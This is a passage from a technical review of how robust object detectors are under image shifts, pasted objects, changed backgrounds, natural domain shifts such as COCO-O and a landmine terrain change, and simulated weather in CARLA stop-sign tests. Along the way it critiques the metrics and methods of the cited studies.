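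They also tested two possible causes of the sensitivity. Giving CenterNet an output map as fine as the input image lowered its ΔAP50 only from 8.1 to 7.6. The other possible cause was photographers' tendency to center objects in the frame, which could encourage a network to rely on position. Aerial photographs lack this bias, yet the retrained detectors had ΔAP50 values between 4.8 and 5.8 on an aerial dataset. Neither factor seems to account for most of the sensitivity.

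A further test gave RetinaNet larger shifts, on a random sample of 100 images:

| Maximum shift | Versions per image | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | ΔAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 4 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 pixels | 16 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 pixels | 64 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 16.7 |
| 15 pixels | 256 | 53.6 | 75.1 | 21.5 |

### Why ΔAP is not the loss from a random shift

The 21.5 points in the last row are the gap between RetinaNet's best and worst scores, not the drop caused by a 15-pixel shift. The unshifted score on these images was 64.2, about midway between the two, and the other rows show a similar pattern. Manfredi and Wang accordingly treat the unshifted score as an average case. A random shift should then lower the score little or not at all on average, because it helps on some images and hurts on others.

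Suppose a detector is tested on 100 images, each containing one car, at four offsets. It finds 70 of the cars at all four offsets, 10 at two, and 20 at none. Choosing a random offset for each image gives 75 detected cars on average, choosing the best gives 80, and choosing the worst gives 70. The range is 10 cars, although the expected loss is zero.

The range also grows with the number of versions to choose from. At a maximum shift of 15 pixels, the search picks from 256 versions of each image, so it has many more chances to find one on which the detector does unusually well or badly. Part of the rise from 6.2 to 21.5 must therefore come from the larger number of versions, even if a shift of 15 pixels is no more disruptive than a shift of one.

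Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, compared the effects of random and worst-case shifts on image classifiers. With shifts of up to one pixel, a random shift changed ResNet-50's label for 5.5% of images, and the worst shift changed it for 13.6%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 8.4% and 30.2%. The wider range increased the random-shift figure by about half and more than doubled the worst-case figure.

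ΔAP is the right measure of how unstable a detector is, or of how much a test score depends on the way the images happen to be framed. Manfredi and Wang remark that ΔAP values are about as large as the accuracy gaps between the three detectors. But a one-pixel shift would reverse a ranking only if it happened to favour the same detector in image after image, which a single camera movement is unlikely to do.

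AP itself is sensitive to small displacements. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) moved a detector's predicted boxes by one pixel and changed nothing else. mAP fell by 8.4%, and by 23.1% on small objects. A ten-pixel-wide box that is one pixel off fails three of COCO's ten overlap thresholds but easily passes the 0.5 threshold, so ΔAP50 mostly reflects lost, gained or relabelled objects. As with the elastic transform, testers must move the annotated boxes along with the pixels.

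### Later networks and video

The result depends on how the image is shifted. Some studies use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on the right reappear on the left. Others move a cropping window across a larger picture, which is closer to turning a camera because new scenery enters on one side. Shifman and Weiss tested a classifier that its designers had made fully stable under cyclic shifts. In about 10% of cases, moving the cropping window by one pixel could still change which image was most similar according to the network's features.

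Much of the evidence on transformers also comes from classifiers. DINOv2, a large vision transformer, kept the same label for 97.6% of images under a random one-pixel shift and for 93.5% under the worst one-pixel shift. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) tested four transformer designs under cyclic shifts and found that their labels became less consistent as the range of shifts widened. Model rankings can reverse between kinds of shift. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under a moving crop, but it beat the designs that mix transformers with convolutional features when the shifts were fractions of a pixel. These figures can't be converted into ΔAP because classifiers don't predict bounding boxes.

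Some detector studies examine results at individual positions instead of an average. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) moved the crop around an object by up to 64 pixels in each direction and examined Faster R-CNN's results across the offsets. This can reveal that a detector misses a person only in one part of the frame, a failure that would hardly affect mAP. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found that shifts of one or two pixels significantly changed a text detector's output.

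In video, the same instability can appear as *detector flicker*: a detector that processes each frame separately misses an object for a moment and then finds it again. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, covers the gap with a predicted box for up to two consecutive frames.

*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) scores stability by comparing a detector's predictions for the same object in frames half a second apart. An object that is in both frames scores 0 if the detector fails to find it in both. One detector scored 79.8% for vehicles and 67.4% for pedestrians.

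Besides shifts, turning objects and changing light can cause flicker, and camera movement can make stable output look unstable. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that a drone's software changed the label at a given pixel between frames 30.25% of the time, or 26.24% after correction for the drone's own movement. The software labelled pixels rather than drawing boxes, but the same correction is necessary before counting a detector's flicker as an error.

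### Pasting an object into a scene

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at many of these places and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and changed one label from chair to couch.

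To see how common this was, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the boxes on the original objects before and after pasting, and gave the match a score that is 1 when every box stays in place with the same class. They counted a position as affected if the score fell below a threshold:

| Positions included | Affected at threshold 0.5 | Affected at threshold 0.95 |
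|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9% |

Most of the changes evidently occurred where the pasted object hid part of another one. The last row is more surprising, since every original object was still in full view. The true effect there could be larger or smaller than the reported figure. The score averages over the whole scene, so if the detector stops detecting one cup among ten objects, the score stays at about 0.9, and the change isn't counted because the threshold is 0.5. But the score also falls if the detector puts several boxes on the pasted object, even if the original boxes stay the same.

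Pasting an object into a photograph leaves an abrupt edge that no camera would produce, and it creates combinations, such as elephants and books, that may never occur in the training images. Either could explain the detector's errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the second explanation by copying an object to another place in the same photograph. The errors still occurred, so they don't require an unfamiliar pair of objects. The copies also had cut edges, so the edges could still explain the errors.

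They favoured a third explanation, *feature interference*, in which the features that a detector uses to label an object also contain information from the object's surroundings. In one image, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box did not correct the label, but when the researchers also blanked the parts of the box that did not show the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Suppression can also carry an effect across a scene. When a box disappears, an overlapping box that it had suppressed may appear and suppress another.

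When an elephant is pasted into a photograph far from a cup and doesn't cover it, the cup's pixels stay the same. If the detector's output for the cup changes, that output depended on something elsewhere in the image, whether the elephant itself or the edges left by pasting it. Researchers have found that changes far from an object can alter its detection. The dispute over edges matters less for this finding than for estimating how often the same thing would happen in real photographs.

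### Changing the background under control

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors, three of them transformer-based descendants of a design called DETR. They kept the object and changed its surroundings. In one test they moved it to another place in the same photograph and filled the hole with generated background. In others they put it on a plain colour or in front of a new natural scene. The table gives the change in the number of missed objects, relative to the original photographs:

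| Detector | Moved within the scene | Plain colour | New natural scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% | +42.6% | +227.1% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% | +6.5% | +90.2% |
| D-FINE-L | +20.7% | +10.8% | +151.5% |
| RF-DETR-L | +12.0% | +9.2% | +183.9% |
| YOLO26M | −0.2% | −2.7% | +158.6% |

The columns come from different sets of images, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. Large percentage increases can also start from a small number of misses. If a detector misses 5 of 100 objects in the original photographs, an increase of 227% means it misses about 16. Even so, YOLO26M did slightly better with no scenery than with the original scenery, and much worse with the wrong scenery, so misleading surroundings seem to do more harm than missing ones.

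To grade the natural scenes, the study measured how strongly each class of object is associated with each type of scene:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log P(o,p) - \log\big(P(o)P(p)\big)}{-\log P(o,p)}$$

Here P(o,p) is the share of images that show scene p and contain object o. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance would predict. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

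This grading helps separate the effect of context from paste artefacts. The share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of the scenes, but by only 3.6% in the middle fifth. Both groups contain pasted objects, so pasting alone can't explain the gap, although the mix of classes may differ between the groups. The researchers repeated the test with five kinds of pasting, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing of edges and brightness. The size of the effect varied, but the pattern was the same each time.

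Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar context mainly stops detectors from forming candidates, and only slightly lowers the scores of those they do form. Two of their measurement choices weaken the evidence for this. They counted a candidate only if its score reached 0.01, so a well-placed box whose score fell below that would count as missing. They also averaged scores only over objects that had a candidate both before and after the context changed, which leaves out the worst cases. They found that false positives fell by 33% to 61% in new natural scenes, but this may simply be because they chose backgrounds without detectable objects, which left less for a detector to label wrongly.

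The average effect also depends heavily on which backgrounds are used. When the researchers selected scenes by how often they occur with an object, without correcting for how common each scene is overall, three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. A statement such as "changing the background doubles the misses" therefore needs a description of the backgrounds.

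Zlotnikov and colleagues used unedited COCO photographs rather than pasting objects into scenes, and sorted about 36,000 objects by how well each suited its scene. AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth. This is only a correlation, since objects in unusual places may also be smaller or harder to see, and typical scenes, such as kitchens, may be more cluttered.

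Some detectors depend much less on context. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed each of 44 seals that a detector had found into 15 new environments. The detector missed only 42 of the resulting 660 seals (6.4%), and almost none in offices and cities. It missed the most on beaches (31.8%), among rocks (18.2%) and in winter scenes (15.9%), where sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animals' features. Backgrounds that resembled the seal or hid its outline affected this detector more than backgrounds where seals don't live.

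## Testing on images that differ naturally from the training data

A tester who corrupts a photograph, shifts it or replaces its background can compare a detector's results on two versions of the same scene. Images that differ naturally from the training data come without such a pair; a cartoon of a dog, for example, has no photographic original. The tester can only compare the detector's accuracy on one collection with its accuracy on another, and people must annotate the new collection from scratch. The gap between the two scores reflects everything that differs between the collections, including the number of objects per image and how carefully the annotators worked.

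### How COCO-O was built

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O* from 6,782 web images and annotated 26,624 objects in them, using COCO's 80 classes. To find images, they searched for a type of picture and a class name. A search for "cartoon + dog" mostly returned one dog in the middle of the frame, which is easy to locate, so they added more classes, as in "cartoon + dog + car", to get busier scenes. COCO-O still has about 5% more single-object images than COCO, but removing some of them at random hardly changed the scores of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

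The six domains run from the one that keeps the most detail of an object to the one that keeps the least. Bad weather changes only an object's appearance. A handmade object, such as an origami animal or a toy, is made of a different material, and a sketch has neither colour nor texture. The table gives the mAP of three detectors in each domain:

| Domain | Images | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | DETR | Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 |
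|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 961 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 35.9 |
| Handmade | 961 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 24.0 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Mean of the six | | 16.4 | 17.1 | 24.9 |
| Ordinary COCO | | 37.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so tattoos count as much as cartoons, although the cartoons contain six times as many annotated objects. The tattoo images contain 1,489 annotated objects, or about 19 per class, which is too few to measure each class's AP precisely.

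The mean also hides where a detector fails. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, beats the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN by 4.6 points on COCO and by 4.9 in bad weather. Its lead shrinks to 0.6 on paintings, and it falls behind on handmade objects, cartoons and sketches. Mao and colleagues conclude that detection transformers generalise worst of all the designs they compared. But for a driving system, the relevant score is the one for bad weather, where DETR keeps slightly more of its COCO score than Faster R-CNN does (71% against 67%).

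Some of the errors also depend on how the annotators chose to label objects. Most detectors miss the characters of *The Powerpuff Girls*, which COCO-O labels as "person". These misses would matter in a tool for searching cartoon archives but would be harmless in a car.

Mao and colleagues present COCO-O as a larger shift than COCO-C using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of features that a trained classifier extracts from two sets of images. The distance from ordinary COCO images is 132 for COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C. Although COCO-O is about three times as far away, Faster R-CNN loses only slightly more of its score on COCO-O (55.7%) than on COCO-C (49.8%), so this kind of distance is a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector will lose.

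### Effective robustness

Like mPC, a COCO-O score partly reflects how good a detector is on ordinary images. *Effective robustness* (ER) is meant to remove this part of the score. Mao and colleagues took 11 older detectors, fitted a straight line to their scores on the two collections, and obtained a slope of 0.45. A detector's ER is the number of points by which it beats the line:

$$\text{ER} = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

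DETR scores 42.0 on COCO, so the line predicts 0.45 × 42.0 = 18.9 on COCO-O. Its actual score is 17.1, so its ER is about −1.8. For Faster R-CNN with the transformer backbone PVTv2-B2, the prediction is 0.45 × 45.6 = 20.52 and the actual score is 24.85, so its ER is about +4.3.

A detector with a positive ER can still lose much of its accuracy under the shift. The PVTv2-B2 detector, for example, loses 20.7 points, close to half of its COCO score. As with rPC, a detector with a lower ER can still be the better choice. DETR has a lower ER than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 (−0.4) but scores 0.7 points higher on COCO-O.

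Because the formula has no constant term, ER is positive exactly when a detector keeps more than 45% of its COCO score under the shift. ER equals the COCO score multiplied by the excess over 45%. If two detectors both keep 55% of their scores, and one has a COCO score of 30 and the other 60, their ERs are 3 and 6, although both lose the same proportion.

ER also depends on the detectors used to fit the line. With a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.45, DETR's ER would be +0.3, and it would count as slightly more robust than expected. The slope matters most for detectors with high COCO scores, because it is multiplied by that score. Typical older detectors near the line, such as SSD and Hybrid Task Cascade, score between about 30 and 42 on COCO. A prediction for a detector that scores 64 extends the line far beyond that range, and changing the slope by 0.05 changes the detector's ER by more than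 three points. Small differences in ER between detectors with very different COCO scores are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

### Large pre-trained detectors and the problem of overlap

Mao and colleagues also tested 53 of the strongest detectors available in 2023. Ranks in the table are among these 53:

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept | ER | Rank on COCO | Rank on COCO-O |
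|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | 90% | +28.9 | 1 | 1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 48.5 | 77% | +20.2 | 2 | 2 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | 93% | +24.9 | 25 | 3 |
| ViTDet-H | 58.7 | 34.3 | 58% | +7.9 | 6 | 12 |
| CenterNet2 | 56.1 | 29.5 | 53% | +4.3 | 14 | 25 |
| FIBER-B | 49.5 | 33.7 | 68% | +11.4 | 33 | 15 |

EVA is built on a vision model with about a billion parameters. GLIP-L and FIBER-B learned from images paired with text. ViTDet-H had the highest ER of the detectors trained only on COCO and ImageNet-1K, but it did not reach the top ten. It scores 7 points higher than GLIP-L on COCO but almost 14 points lower on COCO-O.

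These gains may come from training on similar pictures, as Mao and colleagues warn. They found their test images through web search engines, and the large image-text collections also come from the web. These detectors may therefore have been trained on sketches, just as classifiers trained on LAION-400M have been trained on blurred images. A detector with a high score would still be useful for finding dogs in sketches, but the score wouldn't show that it can handle a style absent from its training data.

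Exact copies would be a more serious problem, because a detector trained on a test image might get that image right and still fail even on other sketches. If the developer has released the training images, testers can look for copies by comparing the test images with them. If not, it is safer to collect new test images made after training ended.

One comparison suggests that more data alone does not help much. Faster R-CNN's ER rose only from −0.4 to +0.3 when Mao and colleagues pretrained it on Objects365, a large collection of everyday photographs with annotated boxes. This fits the suspicion that the kind of picture matters, but Objects365 is also far smaller than the web collections, so the small gain could be due to either the kind of picture or the amount of data.

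*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested three open-vocabulary detectors on COCO-O without training them on it. OWL-ViT scored 26.4 on COCO and 16.0 on COCO-O, YOLO-World scored 39.3 and 23.4, and Grounding DINO scored 48.4 and 41.5. With the slope of 0.45, their ERs are about 4.1, 5.7 and 19.7, respectively.

The test was easier than Mao and colleagues' because the prompt for each image named only the classes present in it. With the prompt "dog, car", a detector can't label a cartoon dog as a horse, so these scores aren't comparable to those of detectors that had to choose among all 80 classes.

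The figure for Grounding DINO is also doubtful because Chhipa and colleagues took its COCO score from the paper that introduced the detector instead of measuring it themselves. In their own tests on corrupted COCO images, Grounding DINO scored only 26.1 under the mildest change in brightness, 22 points below the published score, while YOLO-World scored 33.5. Such a slight change is unlikely to cause so large a drop, so the published score probably comes from a different set-up. Grounding DINO also did better on sketches (44.9) than in bad weather (33.7), while the other two detectors did the opposite. To confirm its apparent robustness, the detector would need to be tested again on both collections with the same prompts and software.

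### A change of terrain reverses the ranking

COCO-O mixes many styles of picture. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, studied a single practical task, in which a detector looks for two types of landmine lying on the ground. A ground robot photographed harmless stand-ins for the mines. The researchers trained 35 versions of nine detector designs on 22,756 images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States, where the terrain, vegetation, slope and camera angle were different. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, and recall:

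| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7 | 39.7 |
| YOLO26-X | 90.2 | 47.7 | 81.6 | 31.6 |
| RF-DETR-L | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 57.5 |
| RT-DETR-L | 80.9 | 22.2 | 74.9 | 21.5 |
| D-FINE-L | 77.7 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 53.7 |

Of the 35 detectors, YOLOv12-S ranked first on Italian terrain but 15th on American terrain, while RF-DETR-L rose from 18th to first. Choosing by ordinary test score would have meant deploying YOLOv12-S, which missed about 60% of the mines on American terrain.

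The Italian scores all lie between 75 and 91, while the American scores range from 19 to 80. The ordinary score barely predicts the shifted one, so a line like the one behind ER would be of little use here. The design family doesn't predict it either. RF-DETR and RT-DETR both descend from DETR but finished at opposite ends of the American ranking. Faster R-CNN, which falls below the line on COCO-O with a ResNet-50 backbone, was among the best in the mine test. A detector's ranking under one natural shift is therefore weak evidence of its ranking under another.

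The researchers set each detector's confidence threshold on Italian images and kept it for the American ones, as a user in a new country would have to do. The largest D-FINE model's precision rose from 91.1% on the Italian images to 97.8% on the American ones, but its recall fell from 76.4% to 36.1%, so it gave few false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the mines. High precision is also easier to achieve on the American images because 81% of them contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images, which leaves fewer empty scenes in which to raise a false alarm.

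Annotation errors had earlier made the shift look much worse than it was. In the original dataset, the class labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images, so correct classifications were counted as errors. Five sizes of YOLOv8 trained on the original labels averaged an mAP of 10.1 on the American images. Correcting the swap and rescoring the same predictions raised the average to 35.0.

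Lekhak and colleagues then relabeled the whole dataset by hand, which also affected scores on the familiar terrain. YOLOv8 models trained on the new labels averaged 87.5 on the Italian test images when scored against the new labels, and 43.0 when scored against the old ones. Label errors are less of a problem in a corruption test, because the clean and corrupted images share the same labels, so any errors affect both scores. In a natural-shift test, the two collections can have different label errors, and the resulting difference in scores can look like a loss of robustness.

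Even with corrected labels, the study can't show what in the American images caused the failures, because the terrain, light, viewpoint, and the colour and size of the mines all changed at once. The detectors also differed in input resolution and pre-training, and each was trained only once. The reversal is large enough to rule out choosing a detector by its Italian score alone, but images from a third country might produce yet another ranking.

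### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

Training methods that help detectors handle synthetic corruptions often help a little in real conditions too, but testers cannot use synthetic tests to predict how large a real loss or gain will be. To measure that, they still need to collect and annotate new images.

The oldest direct evidence comes from Michaelis and colleagues, who trained Faster R-CNN in three ways: on ordinary images, on images restyled as paintings, and on both together. They compared the synthetic benchmarks with two driving datasets. BDD100K contains real street scenes with labels for weather and time of day. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to clear photographs at three densities. In its thickest fog, only about 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. The table gives AP under each condition:

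| Test | Ordinary training | Restyled only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C, mean of all corruptions | 18.2 | 14.1 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes-C, mean of all corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image scored highest in every row, which is why Michaelis and colleagues see a connection between synthetic and natural robustness. But the gain over ordinary training was smaller on the real images of BDD100K (at most 1.0 point) than on the synthetic benchmarks (2.2 and 5.0 points) or in the thickest fog (7.5 points).

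The fog result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fog in Foggy Cityscapes is simulated. It is more realistic than the fog in Cityscapes-C, but it still tests whether one simulation predicts another. BDD100K is therefore the only test on real conditions, and its weather is mild. Many of its "rainy" images show only wet roads, and the ordinary detector lost just 0.2 points on them. It lost 4.2 points (15% of its score) in snow and 8.5 points (28%) at night, compared with about half its score on COCO-C and two-thirds on Cityscapes-C.

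The night results also include a counterexample. Training only on restyled images raised rPC by 15 percentage points on COCO-C and 18 on Cityscapes-C, but the share of daytime accuracy that Faster R-CNN kept at night fell slightly, from 71.7% to 70.0%. These results cover only one detector trained in three ways, so they can illustrate a connection but can't establish how strong it is.

COCO-O gives similarly mixed support. When Mao and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained with restyled images, it scored 20.4 on COCO-O, compared with 16.4 for the ordinary version. This suggests that a method developed against corruptions also helps on natural images, but part of the gain may come from training on images that resemble the test, because the restyled photographs borrow their textures from paintings, which are one of COCO-O's six domains. Across many detectors, Mao and colleagues also found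 that COCO-C scores follow ordinary COCO scores more closely than COCO-O scores do. A high rank on COCO-C may therefore predict little about a detector's rank on sketches or cartoons.

Chhipa and colleagues ran the same three open-vocabulary detectors on both benchmarks. Their published scores average 14.7 for OWL-ViT and 13.3 for YOLO-World over the 15 corruptions at severity 3, but YOLO-World is more than 7 points ahead on COCO-O. The measurements may be inconsistent, so this reversal may not count against synthetic tests. YOLO-World's score under changed brightness drops by 6.5 points between severities 1 and 2 and then by only about one point per step, which suggests that the set-up changed after severity 1.

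*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) examined a detector's internal features rather than measuring its accuracy. It plotted the features that the open-vocabulary detector GLIP-T computes for each image in two dimensions. Some synthetic corruptions, such as hot-air shimmer, made the corrupted images cluster apart from the clean ones, while others, such as motion blur, left the two groups mixed. Real weather in BDD100K produced both patterns. Cloudy and overcast scenes formed separate clusters, but snowy and rainy scenes did not. The rest of the study therefore used hot-air shimmer and motion blur as stand-ins for real conditions.

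The resemblance is suggestive but loose. BDD100K has no clean version of its snowy scenes, so the real maps come from comparing different streets in different weather, while the synthetic maps come from comparing the same pictures with and without corruption. Pathak and colleagues also tuned the synthetic corruptions until the patterns matched, so the match doesn't test a prediction.

The pattern on the map also does not indicate how well the detector works. Before any training on BDD100K, GLIP-T scored 47.4 on overcast scenes, which form a separate cluster, but only 43.7 in snow and 41.7 in rain, which do not. The overcast score was the highest of the five weather types reported, whereas one would expect it to be the lowest if separate clusters meant damaged perception. The comparison is rough because the scenes also differ in what they contain.

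Pathak and colleagues also used their findings on synthetic corruptions to design a small add-on for GLIP-T, which they trained on BDD100K. On DAWN, a separate set of driving images in bad weather, the add-on raised mAP from 33.8 to 36.1. Training the whole detector on BDD100K raised it to 36.0, so training on real driving scenes may explain most of the add-on's gain. But when the four weather types were scored separately, the fully trained detector got worse in fog, rain and sand and stayed the same in snow, so its overall score is misleading.

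*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes the broadest claim, that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real-world shifts. Its evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The study tests segmentation models under both real and synthetic adverse conditions, but it tests detectors only on synthetic corruptions. The finding may carry over to detectors, since they often share backbones with segmentation models. However, detection adds steps such as proposing boxes, scoring them against a threshold and removing duplicates, and a natural shift can cause failures at any of them. To check the claim directly, researchers could run the study's 61 detectors on real photographs of rain, snow and fog, and compare the resulting ranking with the one from synthetic weather.

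## Varying weather, light and occlusion in simulated scenes

In the landmine test, Lekhak and colleagues couldn't tell which of the many differences between Italy and the United States made the detectors fail. A driving simulator avoids this problem because it draws each camera image from a three-dimensional model of a street. A tester can thicken the fog, lower the sun or park a van in front of a sign while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, consider this control the major advantage of synthetic scenes, because testers can study each factor alone and see how the factors interact.

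Photographs offer much less control than simulated scenes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) calls it practically impossible to record the same traffic scene in fog, in rain and at night with real sensors. A laboratory can't reproduce a foggy street, but it does allow control over some factors, such as light level and camera settings. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes a test by Wu and Tsotsos, who photographed five objects at seven light levels with 64 camera settings, 2,240 images in all. The early detectors they tested worked well only in certain ranges of light and settings.

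A simulator also records where every object is, so it can draw bounding boxes without annotators, but these boxes still need checking. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) had to remove "ghost boxes" around objects hidden from the camera by other objects. Otherwise, a detector would be penalized for missing a car that was not visible in the image.

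### A stop sign in 972 scenarios

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how weather, light and obstacles affect the detection of one stop sign. The work comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and uses the open-source driving simulator CARLA. A simulated car approaches the sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) process its camera images. All five were trained on photographs from COCO, not simulated images.

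The main experiment varies six things:

| Variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Cloud | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Rain | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Fog | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23°, 57° |
| Occlusion of the sign | none, low, moderate, high |

The study used a *full factorial design*, running all 972 (3⁵ × 4) combinations of five variables with three levels each and one with four. Another 1,056 scenarios covered CARLA's full range of weather and added signs with altered surfaces and more obstacles, such as trees and poles.

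The percentages are simulator settings, so "67% fog" doesn't correspond to a stated visibility in metres. At −10° the sun is below the horizon and its direction should hardly matter, so the 324 night scenarios form 108 groups of three near-duplicates.

The occlusion levels don't form a single scale either. At the low and moderate levels, a parked ambulance hides part of the sign. At the high level, a fire engine appears to stand behind the sign and camouflage it, which is a change of background. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) measured occlusion more exactly, testing seven detectors on pedestrians who were 0 to 99% hidden, so its results can show how quickly performance declines as less of the person is visible.

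### Detecting the sign in time to stop

A detector that finds the sign only when the car has almost reached it is of little use. Vassilev and colleagues therefore compare the distance at which the detectors become confident with the distance the car needs to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

$$sd = \frac{s \times r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The first term is how far the car travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking.

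At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car covers 13.4 metres before braking. On dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 metres, for a total of about 26 metres. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, braking takes 37.3 metres, for a total of about 51 metres.

At each distance from the sign, the study averages the five detectors' scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero. A scenario passes if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance and stays at or above 0.75 after that.

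The simulated tests all use a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, even in heavy rain. A wet-road scenario therefore passes if the average reaches 0.75 at 30 metres, although the car would stop about 20 metres beyond the sign. The simulated scores the study describes begin at 43.55 metres, so they can't show whether any scenario would meet the wet-road requirement.

Each additional second of reaction time also adds 13.4 metres at this speed. A typical human reaction time is one second. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, but up to 8 seconds when the system disengages.

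### Effects of fog, low sun and occlusion

In clear weather with nothing in front of the sign, the average score rose above 0.75 well before the stopping distance. Many other scenarios also passed, though the study gives no count.

Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects of the five weather and sun variables. YOLOv8's mean score fell as fog increased from 0 to 67%, at every level of occlusion. The study also mapped the standard deviation of YOLOv8's scores for each pair of variables, and found the widest spread in dense fog at night. Because these scores come from a single detector, the spread presumably comes from pooling different scenarios, which would mean that results on foggy nights depend strongly on the remaining conditions.

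Four individual scenarios show the effect of occlusion. In each, the same ambulance partly hides the sign:

| Other conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | just under 13.55 m |
| Rainy night | near 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Rainy day, some cloud | about 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog | near 0 | 11 to 12 m |

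Vassilev and colleagues cite the last case as evidence that several difficulties together make perception worse. But the ambulance alone delayed detection until the car was about 13 metres away, and the bad weather delayed it by at most another 2.5 metres, or less than 0.2 seconds of driving. Measuring how weather and occlusion combine would also require the results for the same weather without the ambulance. The study tested every combination, so it included those scenarios, but it doesn't describe them.

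Weather made the scores less steady. On the rainy night, the average score rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres later before recovering. A driving system that started to brake at the higher score might stop braking when the score dropped.

The harsher scenarios also suggest that the kind of obstacle matters more than the weather. With full cloud, the heaviest rain, 57% fog, a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, the average at 25.55 metres was 0.70, far higher than with the ambulance on a clear day. It then fluctuated above and below 0.75 until the car was about 8 metres away.

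Changing the sign's colour, texture and contrast disrupted detection even in good light. The average was about 0.65 at first, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, rose to 0.70 at 22.55 and fell to 0.42 at 16.55, before settling at a high value at about 8 metres. Whether adding dense fog and a low sun made the altered sign harder to detect depended on the distance. In those conditions, the average was only 0.02 at the stopping distance, compared with 0.40 in clear weather, but it reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, before the clear-weather average had settled.

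The study attributes another failure to glare from a sun straight ahead, but lists the sun's elevation as −10°, which it treats as night elsewhere. Either the number or the explanation must be wrong.

### Agreement among detectors

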